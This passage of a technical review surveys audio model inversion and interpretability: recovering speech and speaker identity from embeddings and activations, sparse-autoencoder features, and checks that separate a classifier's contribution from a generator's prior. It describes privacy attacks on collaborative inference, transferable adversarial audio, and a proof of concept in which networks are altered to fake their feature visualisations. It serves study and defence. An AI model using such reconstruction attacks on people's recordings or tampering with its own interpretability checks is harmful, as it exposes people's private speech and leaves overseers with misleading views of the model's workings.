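In a modified version, they collected 100 such vectors for each target and used a standard decomposition to split them into a set of directions and the strength of each direction. They kept the strengths but replaced the directions with those from real recordings of the most similar human voice they had. The error rate fell to 10.8%. Listeners rated the similarity to the target at 2.78, compared with 3.84 for the genuine speaker.

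The 10.8% figure is much weaker evidence of a leak than it appears, because voice embeddings differ mainly in direction, and the directions came from the substitute voice. A substitute who sounds like the target would get a fairly low error rate without any information from the recogniser. Synthesising speech from the substitute's embedding alone would show how much the attack added.

### Sending activations to a server

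Phones and small sensors often can't run a large network, so they run the first few layers and send the activations to a server that runs the rest. *Ginver* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative model to attack this arrangement, called collaborative inference. *InverCRS* (2025), which Glytsos and McFee cite, applies the same idea to recover audio from intermediate activations. Whoever runs the server or intercepts the activations could therefore try to reconstruct the recording with a learned decoder, as a researcher would.

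Running more layers on the device is one defence, but *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* found that a later split is not always safer for image networks. Safety depends on whether the activations still describe the details of the input or represent something closer to the network's decision. The speech recogniser fits this pattern, since the voice stayed almost intact through four convolutional layers and then faded quickly in the recurrent ones.

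Another possible defence is to send fewer values. To test the assumption that this protects privacy, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, separate the values a device sends from their positions. The positions could also reveal something, because they show which units responded. Other defences obscure the activations. Xia et al. (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, added a training objective to several of these defences and report that resistance to inversion rose by an average of 13% to 48% without loss of accuracy. These results are not for audio.

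The most useful measurements for sound are in *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026), which studies a sensor that detects whether an office is occupied. A small network on the device turns each second of sound into one short vector, and only the vector leaves the room. Chae and Son attacked several versions by rebuilding speech and passing it to a speech recogniser. Separately, they trained a classifier to pick the speaker out of 40 people, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The last column gives the chance that a second with human sounds scores higher than one without, on real office recordings. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

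| What the device sends | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram, 100 frames a second | 94.3% | 98.2% | – |
| Mean and spread of each mel band, once a second | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.68 |
| 32-number embedding | 0.9% | 76.8% | 0.83 |
| The same, with background level subtracted | 0.7% | 68.6% | 0.87 |
| The same, trained to hide the speaker | 0.5% | 55.3% | 0.87 |
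| 8-number embedding, background subtracted | 0.1% | 46.6% | 0.86 |
| Probabilities of 16 sound classes, background subtracted | 0.3% | 47.1% | 0.87 |
| Probabilities, trained to hide the speaker | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Loudness only, 80 values a second | 0.9% | 22.4% | 0.62 |

The recogniser got as many words from the mel spectrogram as from the original audio, 94.5%. Summarising each second removes practically all of the words but, on its own, almost none of the speaker's identity. Chae and Son suggest that pitch range and timbre survive averaging because they stay fairly constant through an utterance, while the quick changes that make up words are lost.

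"Trained to hide the speaker" means that a second network is trained to identify the speaker from the embedding, while the encoder is trained to make that identification fail. This differs from adversarial training on altered inputs. Training to hide the speaker helped less than using a smaller embedding. Combining the two lowered speaker identification further, to 33.6%, but it also lowered detection to 0.74 and let an attacker tell men from women 85.5% of the time instead of 66.7%. Nothing in the training discouraged the encoder from revealing sex.

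The speaker test favours the attacker, who has clean, labelled speech from all 40 people, recorded close to the microphone. A real office adds distance, echo and other noise. The word test may underestimate what an attacker could recover, because it shows only that one decoder and one recogniser failed.

General-purpose embeddings can also reveal who is speaking. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify speakers from four widely used kinds of embedding, using one two-second clip of each person. With five speakers, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right 72% of the time with embeddings from a version of CLAP and 43% with those from YAMNet, the lowest figure. Five people are too few to rank the encoders reliably. Still, a CLAP embedding was among the worst in the music test at leading back to the right clip,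 so an embedding that produces a poor reconstruction may still reveal who was speaking.

### Which information survives

Words can be recovered from spectrograms and from the layers of a speech recogniser, but mostly not from embeddings that summarise a second or more of general sound. Even a small embedding has enough space for them. People say two or three words a second, and choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 16 bits, so the words in a second of speech would fit into about 50 bits. An embedding of 32 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, has 1,024 bits. The occupancy encoder dropped the words because it could detect speech without them.

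The speaker's identity follows nearly the opposite pattern, fading in the late layers of an ordinary speech recogniser, which has to give the same transcript for the same words in any voice, but persisting in embeddings trained on general sound. The usual training for these embeddings doesn't reward removing it, and because it changes slowly, averaging over time preserves it.

Even a single vector representing five seconds of music preserves timbre and the mix of instruments, because these help to classify a sound or match it to a description. Exact pitch and timing, which need finer resolution in time and frequency, were mostly missing from VGGish and CLAP, partly present in ConvNeXt and nearly complete in EnCodec.

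Gradients are an exception because the gradient of a network's first layer depends directly on that layer's input. It can therefore retain information about a voice or a background hum that later layers would have discarded.

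## Do real recordings explain a network better than synthesised sounds?

An engineer can find out what a unit responds to without synthesising any sound, by playing thousands of recordings to the network and listening to the ones that activate the unit most. This needs no gradient, vocoder or prior, and the results are always perceptually plausible because they are real recordings. But the search can only find sounds that are in the collection, and a recording usually contains much more than the sound the unit responds to.

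### Listening to the strongest clips

Speech recognisers suit this method because people can name most of what they hear in a short clip of speech. In Jasper, a recogniser with ten blocks of convolutional layers, the 20 half-second clips that most strongly activate a feature often share a phoneme or a word. Features in shallow layers tend to respond to single phonemes, and those in deeper layers to phoneme combinations and longer words.

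Many shallow features in Jasper also respond most strongly to one gender, which accounts for at least 19 of their top 20 clips. If the collection contained equal numbers of men and women, chance would produce this imbalance in about one in 25,000 features. Such features become rarer with depth, much as the speaker's voice faded in deeper layers when Li, Yuan and Lee rebuilt speech from other recognisers. Looking only at the top 20 clips exaggerates small differences, though. A feature that responds to "o" in any voice, but slightly more strongly in a low one, could have only men in its top 20. Averaging each word's activation over many speakers before ranking the words reduces this effect.

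Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, applied the same method to the smallest version of the speech recogniser Whisper, using 10,000 two-second clips. Of the first 50 units in one layer, 37 seemed to respond to a particular speech sound or a small group of them. Two responded to noise and one to a microphone turning on, and Reid left the other ten unlabelled.

Some of the labels became less clear when Reid also listened to clips that activated the units more weakly. Two units that had each seemed to respond to a single phoneme turned out to respond to more than one. One responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and the other to "c" and "g". "Sh", "ch" and "j" all contain a similar hiss, and hard "c" and hard "g" differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Each unit may respond to an acoustic pattern that its phonemes share, which would make a single phoneme the wrong label.

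Real recordings can show what activates a unit weakly, which matters because most recordings don't push a unit to its extreme. *Feature Visualization* counts this as a big advantage of real examples, since optimisation generally returns one extremely positive example. However, Reid warns that relying on a dataset may bias the features people find, and suggests developing an optimisation method that works for audio as a next step.

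### Sounds that occur together

A unit's strongest clips can share a sound that plays no part in the unit's response. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, found a likely case in a network that learned from unlabelled audio. They looked for neurons that respond to few classes of sound, using the entropy

−Σ_c q_c log q_c

where q_c is the share of clips of class c that activate the neuron, scaled so that the shares for all classes add up to one. The entropy is 0 for a neuron that responds to a single class and about 3.9 for one that responds equally to 50.

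They did this for two collections of everyday sounds and compared the results. The neurons for "Train" overlapped more with those for "Wind" than with the other collection's "Train" neurons, probably because train recordings often have wind in the background. Such neurons might respond to wind, to trains or to a rumble common to both. We can't tell which by using more train recordings from windy places.

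Switching neurons off tests whether they matter to the classifier's decision. Kawamura and colleagues switched off 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, and accuracy fell for both emotions. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the emotions. But this doesn't show what in the sound activates the neurons. Finding that out requires recordings in which the two sounds occur separately, or test sounds made for the purpose.

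McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, used synthesised sounds to study networks that generate music. With pure tones that differed only in pitch, the activations of single units had an average absolute correlation of 0.45 with pitch. With pulses that differed only in tempo, the average correlation with tempo was 0.76. With real music, the average over four properties of the sound was 0.25. Real recordings can therefore hide a unit's response to a property, as well as suggest a false one, because many other properties change at the same time.

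### Directions instead of units

Single units may be the wrong things to listen to. If a network represents more features than it has units, as Gorton and Lewis assume in their account of adversarial structure, each feature is a direction that combines many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for these directions. It turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list f, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds h from the list:

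f = σ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here σ keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖². Each entry in f corresponds to one direction in the layer. Researchers listen to the clips that activate an entry, as they would for a unit, and hope to hear a single kind of sound.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, which learned from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden segments. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or sighs, and two in HuBERT marked where speech begins and ends.

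Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the same HuBERT activations to test whether the features depend on the random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if they were active on largely the same parts of the data. In layer 1, only 7% of the features recurred. The share rose to 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7 and 70% in layer 10, then fell to 51% in layer 12. Aparin and colleagues' summary that more than half recur is true only of the late layers. An engineer who names a feature in layer 1 may be describing something specific to one training run, even if the feature's clips sound alike.

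The features don't separate speech sounds cleanly, either. Aparin and colleagues took recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet and deleted features in order of how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowels. They had to delete 1,152 features, or 19%, to erase "A" almost completely. The other vowels remained recognisable until the researchers had deleted more than 27%, so there is some separation, but a single vowel is still spread over hundreds of features.

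Changing a network's features and observing its output gives evidence about their influence that listening to sounds can't provide. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 features that best predicted these errors and shifted them in the opposite direction. The rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as large nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. The result of the smaller shift shows that the 100 features together influence the decision, but it doesn't confirm that any single feature has been labelled correctly.

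In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that also accepts sound, and improved how clips are chosen. A short burst can give a clip a high average activation, so they multiplied the average by the share of the clip during which the feature is active. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for a tenth of one clip and of 1 throughout another. Both clips average 1, but the first scores 0.1 and the second 1. Names based on clips chosen this way matched the labels of a sound collection better than names based on the average or the share alone. This method would suit a feature for rain better than one for a door slam, which is always short.

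For each of 50 features, experts listened to the chosen clips and rated how well an automatically generated name described them. The names averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names of ordinary units. The difference is large, but the experts judged the names against the clips that best represented each feature. Reid's units also seemed clear in their strongest clips, so the ratings don't show whether the names fit weaker activations.

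### Letting software name the features

A large network has far too many units for people to check each one by listening. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automates the work with a method called Audio Network Dissection. A captioning model describes every clip in words, and a language model summarises what the descriptions of the clips that activate a unit most strongly have in common. The method then drops any point that also appears in the summary for the weakest clips. This removes descriptions that don't help to distinguish what the unit responds to, such as "clear sound" when every recording in the collection is clear.

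Output units make a convenient test because each belongs to a known class. One version of the method labels each unit with the closest match from a list of class names. It labelled all 50 units correctly in a classifier of 50 everyday sounds, and 76% and 58% of units correctly in two less accurate classifiers.

Hidden units have no correct answer to compare their summaries with. Wu and colleagues first asked online workers to describe groups of clips, but the results were unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to describe what several sounds have in common. They then rated the summaries for 120 hidden units themselves, giving an average of 3.49 out of 5.

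Another experiment removed all the units whose descriptions mentioned a given class, typically about 2,800. In the best classifier, this lowered the score for that class by 10.7 and the scores for other classes by 6.8. Removing 3,000 random units lowered both by about 13.5. The descriptions therefore contain some information about what the units do, but removing the matching units also lowered the scores for unrelated sounds nearly two-thirds as much.

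The captioning model limits what this method can discover, somewhat as a generator limits an inversion. Aparin and colleagues used a model trained mostly on music and everyday sounds, and it described a feature as a man speaking, though the feature responds to the syllable "ba".

In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) convert measurements of each clip into tags instead of using captions. A clip in the top quarter for high-frequency content gets the tag "Bright", for example, and one in the bottom quarter "Dark". Software then looks for a combination of tags, such as "Soft AND Melodic", that fits the clips that strongly activate a neuron but not those that barely activate it. They confirm the combination only if at least half of the matching clips in a separate set strongly activate the neuron. This tests the combination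 as a prediction about new recordings, which is an improvement on only describing old ones. However, their classifiers receive the same measurements as input, so the tags may work less well for networks that learn their own features from sound.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for faults in a classifier without examining its units. They silence different 100-millisecond segments of a clip, see how the classifier's output changes, and keep the most important tenth. Six models describe what remains, and a language model looks for ideas that recur across 30 clips of a class. They keep an idea only if at least three of the six models produce it.

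To test this, they built training sets with deliberate faults, such as applause that always came with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned to rely on the extra sound. In the worst case, running liquid appeared in the training set only with women's speech, and the classifier's recall (averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips) fell from 85% to 58% when the speech was missing. The method exposed three of the four faults by returning the labels laughter, male speech and speaking. For the classifier that relied on wind to recognise birds, it returned only "continuous sound". It also made a few mistakes, such as "explosion" for applause, which someone can correct by listening to the segments.

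### Playing only part of a recording

Silencing whole segments can't separate two sounds that occur at the same time. A mask over the spectrogram can, if the sounds occupy different frequencies. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* describes a method called L-MAC, which trains a decoder to choose the parts of a recording that matter to a fixed classifier. The decoder receives the classifier's activations for the recording and outputs a mask M, a table of ones and zeros the same size as the full magnitude spectrogram X. Its training minimises

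λ_in · L(M ⊙ X) − λ_out · L((1 − M) ⊙ X) + R(M)

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables cell by cell. L is the classifier's loss, with the label it gave the whole recording treated as correct. The first term rewards masks whose selected part gets the same label. The second rewards those whose leftover part does not, and R penalises large masks. Because the target is the classifier's own label, the method can also explain its mistakes.

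The selected cells keep the recording's phases, so the software can play them without a vocoder. If the classifier takes mel spectrograms, the software computes one after applying the mask.

The table compares L-MAC with two other methods on everyday sounds mixed with speech. Grad-CAM uses gradients at one of the classifier's layers to highlight regions of the input. "Same label" is the share of clips whose selected part gets the same label as the whole recording. "More confident" is the share for which the classifier's confidence in that label is higher on the selected part than on the whole recording.

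| Method | Spectrogram kept | Same label | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 5% | 83% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM | 22% | 73% | 20% |
| Listen to Interpret | 16% | 18% | 2% |

On test recordings like those in training, the classifier gave L-MAC's selections the same label only 42% of the time, though this was still the best result. That figure may be too low, because most of the numbers in that table, including the measures of mask concentration, are almost exactly half of those for other recordings, which suggests a difference in scaling. *LMAC-TD* (2024) describes a successor that produces its explanations as waveforms and reports higher faithfulness scores.

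These measures favour L-MAC, because it trains its decoder to make the classifier confident about the selected part. A mask can also contain adversarial structure, even though it only removes energy, because it can remove many different combinations of cells. For example, the invented classifier recognises "stop" by gaps in the high frequencies, so a mask could change the label of a "go" recording without changing the word people hear.

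Two checks make this less of a worry for L-MAC. New classifiers lost accuracy faster when trained without the cells L-MAC marked as most important than when trained without random cells, so the marked cells must contain evidence that other classifiers can use. Randomising the classifier's weights also changed L-MAC's masks, whereas it left Grad-CAM's nearly the same.

Fifteen people rated how well the selections matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class, and were told to consider sound quality too. On five random mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64 out of 100 and Listen to Interpret 51. Extra training to make the selections more like the original recording raised L-MAC's average to about 67, but the stronger settings lowered its faithfulness scores. The ratings can't measure faithfulness, because a program that perfectly isolated a barking dog would get top ratings even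 if the classifier had recognised the dog by its echo.

### What people learn from real and synthetic examples

Real recordings would probably not expose the fault in the "stop" classifier. The clips that activate it most strongly would sound like ordinary speech, because the gaps are faint and every clip also contains the word. A mask can't make a gap audible, but an unconstrained search could reproduce the gaps. Real clips also can't show how a network responds to unrecorded sounds, which matters to anyone worried about an attack.

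Olah and colleagues make the more general argument in *Feature Visualization* that synthesising an input by optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs with the cause. If a unit responds to wind but not to trains, optimising a sound for it should not add a train. But optimisation may add adversarial structure instead, and a strong prior may put the train back if it comes from recordings in which wind and trains usually occur together.

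Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether real or synthesised images better help people predict what activates an image network. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate part of the network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate that part more. They were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with real photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a real photograph and 65% with a synthesised image. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

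The test may favour real photographs because the new images were also real photographs, with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is a good answer for someone who wants to predict a recogniser's everyday errors, but not for someone who wants to know what other inputs could trigger it.

People can tell which of two different photographs activates a unit more without knowing which feature causes the activation, since features such as a dog's eye and a dog's face usually appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore showed people two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Participants were right 60%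 of the time without any examples, 68% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with real photographs and other alternatives. Even on this causal question, synthetic images had no significant advantage over the alternatives, and combining them with real photographs didn't help either.

Nobody appears to have run either experiment with sound. The first would be simple to adapt. People would hear real or synthetic sounds that strongly activate a unit, then predict which of two new recordings activates it more. For the second, an experimenter could remove the wind from one copy of a recording and the train from another. Synthetic examples would probably do worse than they did in vision, because optimised sounds are often noise. Real clips may also lose some of their advantage, since people can compare nine photographs at a glance but have to hear nine clips in sequence and remember them.

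## How can one tell what came from the classifier and what from the prior?

A strong generator produces natural-sounding audio regardless of what the classifier contributes, so naturalness is not evidence about the classifier. To find out where a feature came from, a researcher has to change only the classifier, the prior or the judge and see how the result changes.

Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain scans have the same problem, and Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express it as a ratio:

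Λ = P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

Here C means that the output looks convincing, and T means that it carries information from its supposed source. Observing C multiplies the odds of T by Λ. In their illustration, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, because the generator makes both realistic. Λ is then about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability of T to only 51%. Suppose the same reconstruction is instead tested by using it to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%. Λ is then 90, which raises the probability of T from 50% to 99%.

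Realism is weaker evidence of a faithful reconstruction than it used to be. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) points out that people trusted realistic pictures partly because they were hard to produce, and generative models have made them easier to produce. Similarly, a better vocoder makes an inverted clip more convincing without adding any information about the classifier.

### Convincing results that prove little

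In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) generated fluent speech that contains no words. They took a diffusion model from a system that turns silent video of a speaker's lips into sound, and gave it a description of a voice but no video. Two programs that predict human ratings of speech quality, DistillMOS and UTMOSv2, could not distinguish the gibberish from real talks. An automatic quality score, like the one Makarov and Gerkmann reported for their guided digits, therefore can't show that a clip contains the intended word.

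Programs that include a language model did better, because they estimate how plausible the words are. In a separate test, ten people transcribed clips from several lip-reading systems. The listeners' error rates had a correlation of 0.01 with scores from DistillMOS and 0.58 with scores from TWIST, a language model for speech. Another method transcribes the clip and then uses a text model to estimate how likely the transcript is. Its correlation was 0.59 with a weaker transcriber and 0.50 with a stronger one, probably because the stronger one turns unclear sound into coherent text. A program used to evaluate reconstructions can therefore have its own prior, which can hide the errors that the researcher is looking for.

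Untrained networks can also produce convincing sound. Antognini, Hoffman and Weiss (2018), in *Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures*, imitated recordings of textures such as wind chimes and tapping. They passed each recording through six small networks, each with one layer of 512 random filters, and measured how strongly every pair of filters in a network responded together over the whole clip:

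G_μν = (1/T) Σ_t F_tμ F_tν

F_tμ is the response of filter μ at time t, and T is the number of time steps. They then adjusted a random input until its values of G matched those of the recording, with extra terms to preserve rhythm and discourage copying. A network trained on about a million labelled clips gave no better textures than the random filters. *Sound texture synthesis using convolutional neural networks* (2019), which proposes a rival method, calls the results convincing but notes that producing them takes careful tuning.

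The detail came from the recording, and the random filters only had to pass it on. Six networks with 512 filters each give about 788,000 different values of G, while the spectrogram of a five-second clip has only about 321,000 values at the resolution used. Speech and music sounded good only when the method more or less copied the original. A good representation inversion is therefore weak evidence that a layer learned anything about sound in training.

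Feature visualisations can also mislead by showing something unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Don't trust your eyes*. They trained a small detector to distinguish photographs from the images that occur during a visualisation search, and built it into an image classifier as a switch. The "feather" unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but during a search it responded to something else, such as a doughnut, so the search produced a doughnut. They could make the visualisations of last-layer units show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

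They also did this without a detector, by adding units that stay inactive unless an activation is higher than any photograph produces. Searches usually reach activations high enough to trigger these units, and accuracy did not change at all. The same change would probably work on an audio classifier, since searches on the singing detector also produced scores far above those of real music.

Few engineers have to worry about sabotage, and Geirhos and colleagues present these alterations as a proof of concept. They also prove more generally that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict whether a new input's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This worst-case result shows that another network with the same extremes and different behaviour exists, but not that ordinary training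 produces one.

### Testing the finished sound

The easiest check, already described for vocoders, is to feed the finished clip back to the classifier and see whether the score has dropped sharply. A high score proves little, because the search selected the clip for its score, and even static with adversarial structure easily passes.

This check is stricter when it compares activations inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues did this for visualisations and photographs of the same class at each layer of an unaltered network. On their scale, 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only after that. In those earlier layers, a visualisation was about as similar to photographs of its class as a photograph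 of something else would be.

An audio version of this test would compare the network's responses to a reconstructed "yes" with its responses to real recordings of "yes" and of other words. Low similarity in the middle layers would mean that the network produces the clip's score in an unusual way, so the clip may tell us little about how the network handles speech. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a pass is necessary but not sufficient. A pass is even weaker evidence when the prior is strong, because a generator that produced an ordinary "yes" with no help from the classifier would also pass.

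### Taking the classifier away

Running the generator without the classifier shows what the prior produces by itself. These clips should start from the same random codes as the clips made with the classifier. If the two sets sound equally good and equally like the target, the classifier has added nothing a listener can detect. *BrainBits* (2024) made this comparison for reconstructions from brain activity and found that generators given no brain signal score far higher than most people would expect.

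The comparison has to include the researcher's selection of results, so if the published examples are the best of 20, the unguided examples should be too. If 2% of a generator's unguided clips sound like a siren, someone who makes 20 clips and keeps the best will have a siren 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, cites convincing pictures that researchers obtained from randomised brain data in this way.

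A clear difference between the sounds generated with and without guidance shows that the classifier influenced the result, but it can make that influence look larger than it was. If sirens appear only with guidance, the classifier may have contributed only a rising pitch, and the generator may have added the rest because rising pitches in its training data usually came from sirens.

Another option is to run the same search on a copy of the classifier with random weights. If the results change a lot, they depend on what the network learned, but if they barely change, they come from the prior, the network's design or the search. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* randomised its classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, to see when the explanations began to change. One random copy isn't enough. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) describes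 a test that used ten untrained copies of a music classifier and compared explanations across many songs, because a single explanation may look reasonable whether or not the network has learned anything.

This check also matters for methods that label a network's features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights. Its conclusion covers only the overall scores and leaves open whether the features of trained models contain more.

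Comparison with a randomly weighted network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges. Almost any effect of training is enough to pass it, including the effect of a fault. A random network may also have such weak gradients that the search hardly moves, and the comparison then mostly reflects the step size. The paper suggests intermediate comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy. For a siren detector, a copy trained on the same recordings with shuffled labels would also be useful.

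### Changing the prior

If the search is repeated with a different generator, features that appear both times are more likely to come from the classifier, and features that change probably came from one of the generators. Vocoders and settings also count as priors. *AuraSE* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning up noisy speech, notes that generative systems of this kind can change words or drift from the speaker's voice while still sounding excellent. Their output depends on the guidance strength and the number of steps, yet most studies report one fixed setting.

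Two generators trained on similar recordings may share biases. If both learned that trains come with wind, both will add wind. They can also share gaps, so a fault that neither can reproduce will be missing from both sets of clips. At least one search should therefore use no generator, only a weak penalty on size or roughness.

### Asking another classifier

If a separately trained classifier gives the clip the same label, the clip probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the network that guided the search. If the second classifier gives a different label, either the clip is made of such quirks or that classifier is bad at the task, and testing it on real recordings can show which. In the work of Soomro and colleagues, a twin classifier gave the intended label to only 7.6% of the clips made by direct search, compared with 67.5% of those made through a decoder.

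A second classifier's recognition of a reconstruction is much weaker evidence than it looks. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructed faces that did not show the intended person and gave them to classifiers trained on the same people as the one under attack. These classifiers still labelled 74% to 98% of the faces as the intended person. When ordinary photographs of strangers were paired with random names, the classifiers gave the paired name less than 1% of the time. Partial likenesses could explain some of this difference, because a classifier must assign every face to someone and the right hair or jaw might be enough, but the difference is far too large to ignore. When the researchers had a general-purpose AI model compare the reconstructions with real photographs, the attacks' measured success rates were below 80% in every setup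 they reassessed, although several had scored above 90% by the usual method.

Speech models can share errors too, especially when they are built on the same base model. *TransferBreaker* reports that altered recordings made with a public speech recogniser also mislead versions of it fine-tuned on other data. The average word error rate across three languages and four base models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Two siren detectors built on the same public model are therefore not independent checks, even if different teams trained them on different recordings.

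Using a model with a different design helps in some cases. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, altered recordings raised the word error rate of a related model from 2% to as much as 19% but did not work on Whisper, which takes spectrograms instead of waveforms. However, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes altered speech, made with a neural vocoder, that transferred from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. These experiments are indirect evidence about inversions because they count any wrong transcript as a success, whereas an inverted clip has to get one particular label. *Hearing the Unspoken* cites earlier work in which changes aimed at a particular transcript were unlikely to transfer.

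The best second classifier therefore has different training data, a different base and a different kind of input. An adversarially trained classifier is also useful. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) scores the same saved faces with an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier. Since the faces don't change, any disagreement must come from the choice of classifier. As with the twin classifier, though, the generator may still have supplied the evidence when a reconstruction passes.

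### Identifying the result

When trying to recover a particular recording, researchers can test whether the reconstruction identifies the original among many others, as in the comparison of music embeddings. Good overall sound quality can't by itself produce success well above chance, but a failure may be due to the decoder.

How hard this test is depends on the distractors and on how similarity is measured. If the original is a woman speaking and the alternatives are dogs and drills, a reconstruction with any speech in it will pass. Good distractors would be other sentences by the same woman in the same room. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis, in which they took part, of a brain study that reconstructed images. The reconstructions were matched to the right image out of two about 75% of the time when similarity was measured on the same features that the reconstruction method had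 optimised. When the pixels were compared directly, the same reconstructions did little better than chance.

A class inversion has no original sound for listeners to find, so they can name the class instead. They must not see the label first, but the raters in the study by Soomro and colleagues did, as did the listeners in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*. The metamer experiments avoided this problem by having people choose a word from a long list.

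If listeners can name the class, the clip contains something specific to it, though the generator may have supplied it. One check is to compare how often they name the same class for unguided clips. If listeners can't name the class, the clip is implausible but may still be faithful to the classifier, like the static that exposed the gaps in the "stop" recordings. A listening test alone therefore can't distinguish a useless inversion from one that reveals a fault.

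### Planting a fault

All these checks examine a network whose workings nobody knows, but a researcher can also train a classifier with a known fault and see whether the inversion reveals it. Bolaños and colleagues' study of sounds such as applause with laughter shows how to do this properly, though their method explains real recordings instead of synthesising new ones.

They first checked that each classifier had learned the planted fault by testing it on recordings with and without the extra sound. The dog classifier, trained on dogs with a ticking clock, had a recall of 79.1% with the clock and 79.7% without it, so it had not learned to rely on the clock. Without this check, they would have wrongly counted the missing clock as a failure of their method. They also trained five classifiers on clean recordings, and the method never returned the planted sounds for these. Without this comparison,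 a method that reported laughter for every applause classifier would have looked successful.

A method that finds the planted fault can detect faults of that kind, but if it misses the fault, its failure to find others like it is no evidence that they are absent. Planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones because the researcher has to think of them first, so a method that finds loud laughter may still miss a faint hum.

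### Scores that disagree

Averaging the checks into one number would hide failures, because each check measures something different. Adversarial static passes the feedback test but fails with listeners. A generator that produces realistic sounds can do well with listeners, yet it may give the same result when the classifier is replaced by a random network.

Scores meant to measure the same thing can disagree. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* compares each reconstructed music clip with its original in two ways, by the distance between their spectrograms and by their similarity in the generator's compressed representation. The absolute correlations between the two measures were only 0.02 to 0.17, so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. Both measures improve from the weakest encoder to the strongest, but one apparently does little to predict the other for individual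 clips. The study's retrieval results use the generator's representation, and a different measure of similarity might have found different clips.

A score can also become less informative when researchers apply it to a new kind of sound. De Oliveira and colleagues found that DistillMOS correlated at 0.77 with the rate of wrong phonemes in noisy recordings but only 0.31 in generated speech. For a program that predicts intelligibility, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.10. Noise makes speech both sound bad and hard to understand, so either property predicts the other in noisy recordings, but a generator can produce speech with one problem and not the other.

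### A worked example: the siren detector

In an invented example, a city uses a detector to find sirens in street recordings. Most of the siren training clips came from one recorder, which adds a faint hum at 50 Hz and its multiples, while the clips of other sounds came from many devices. The engineers suspect that the detector relies on the hum.

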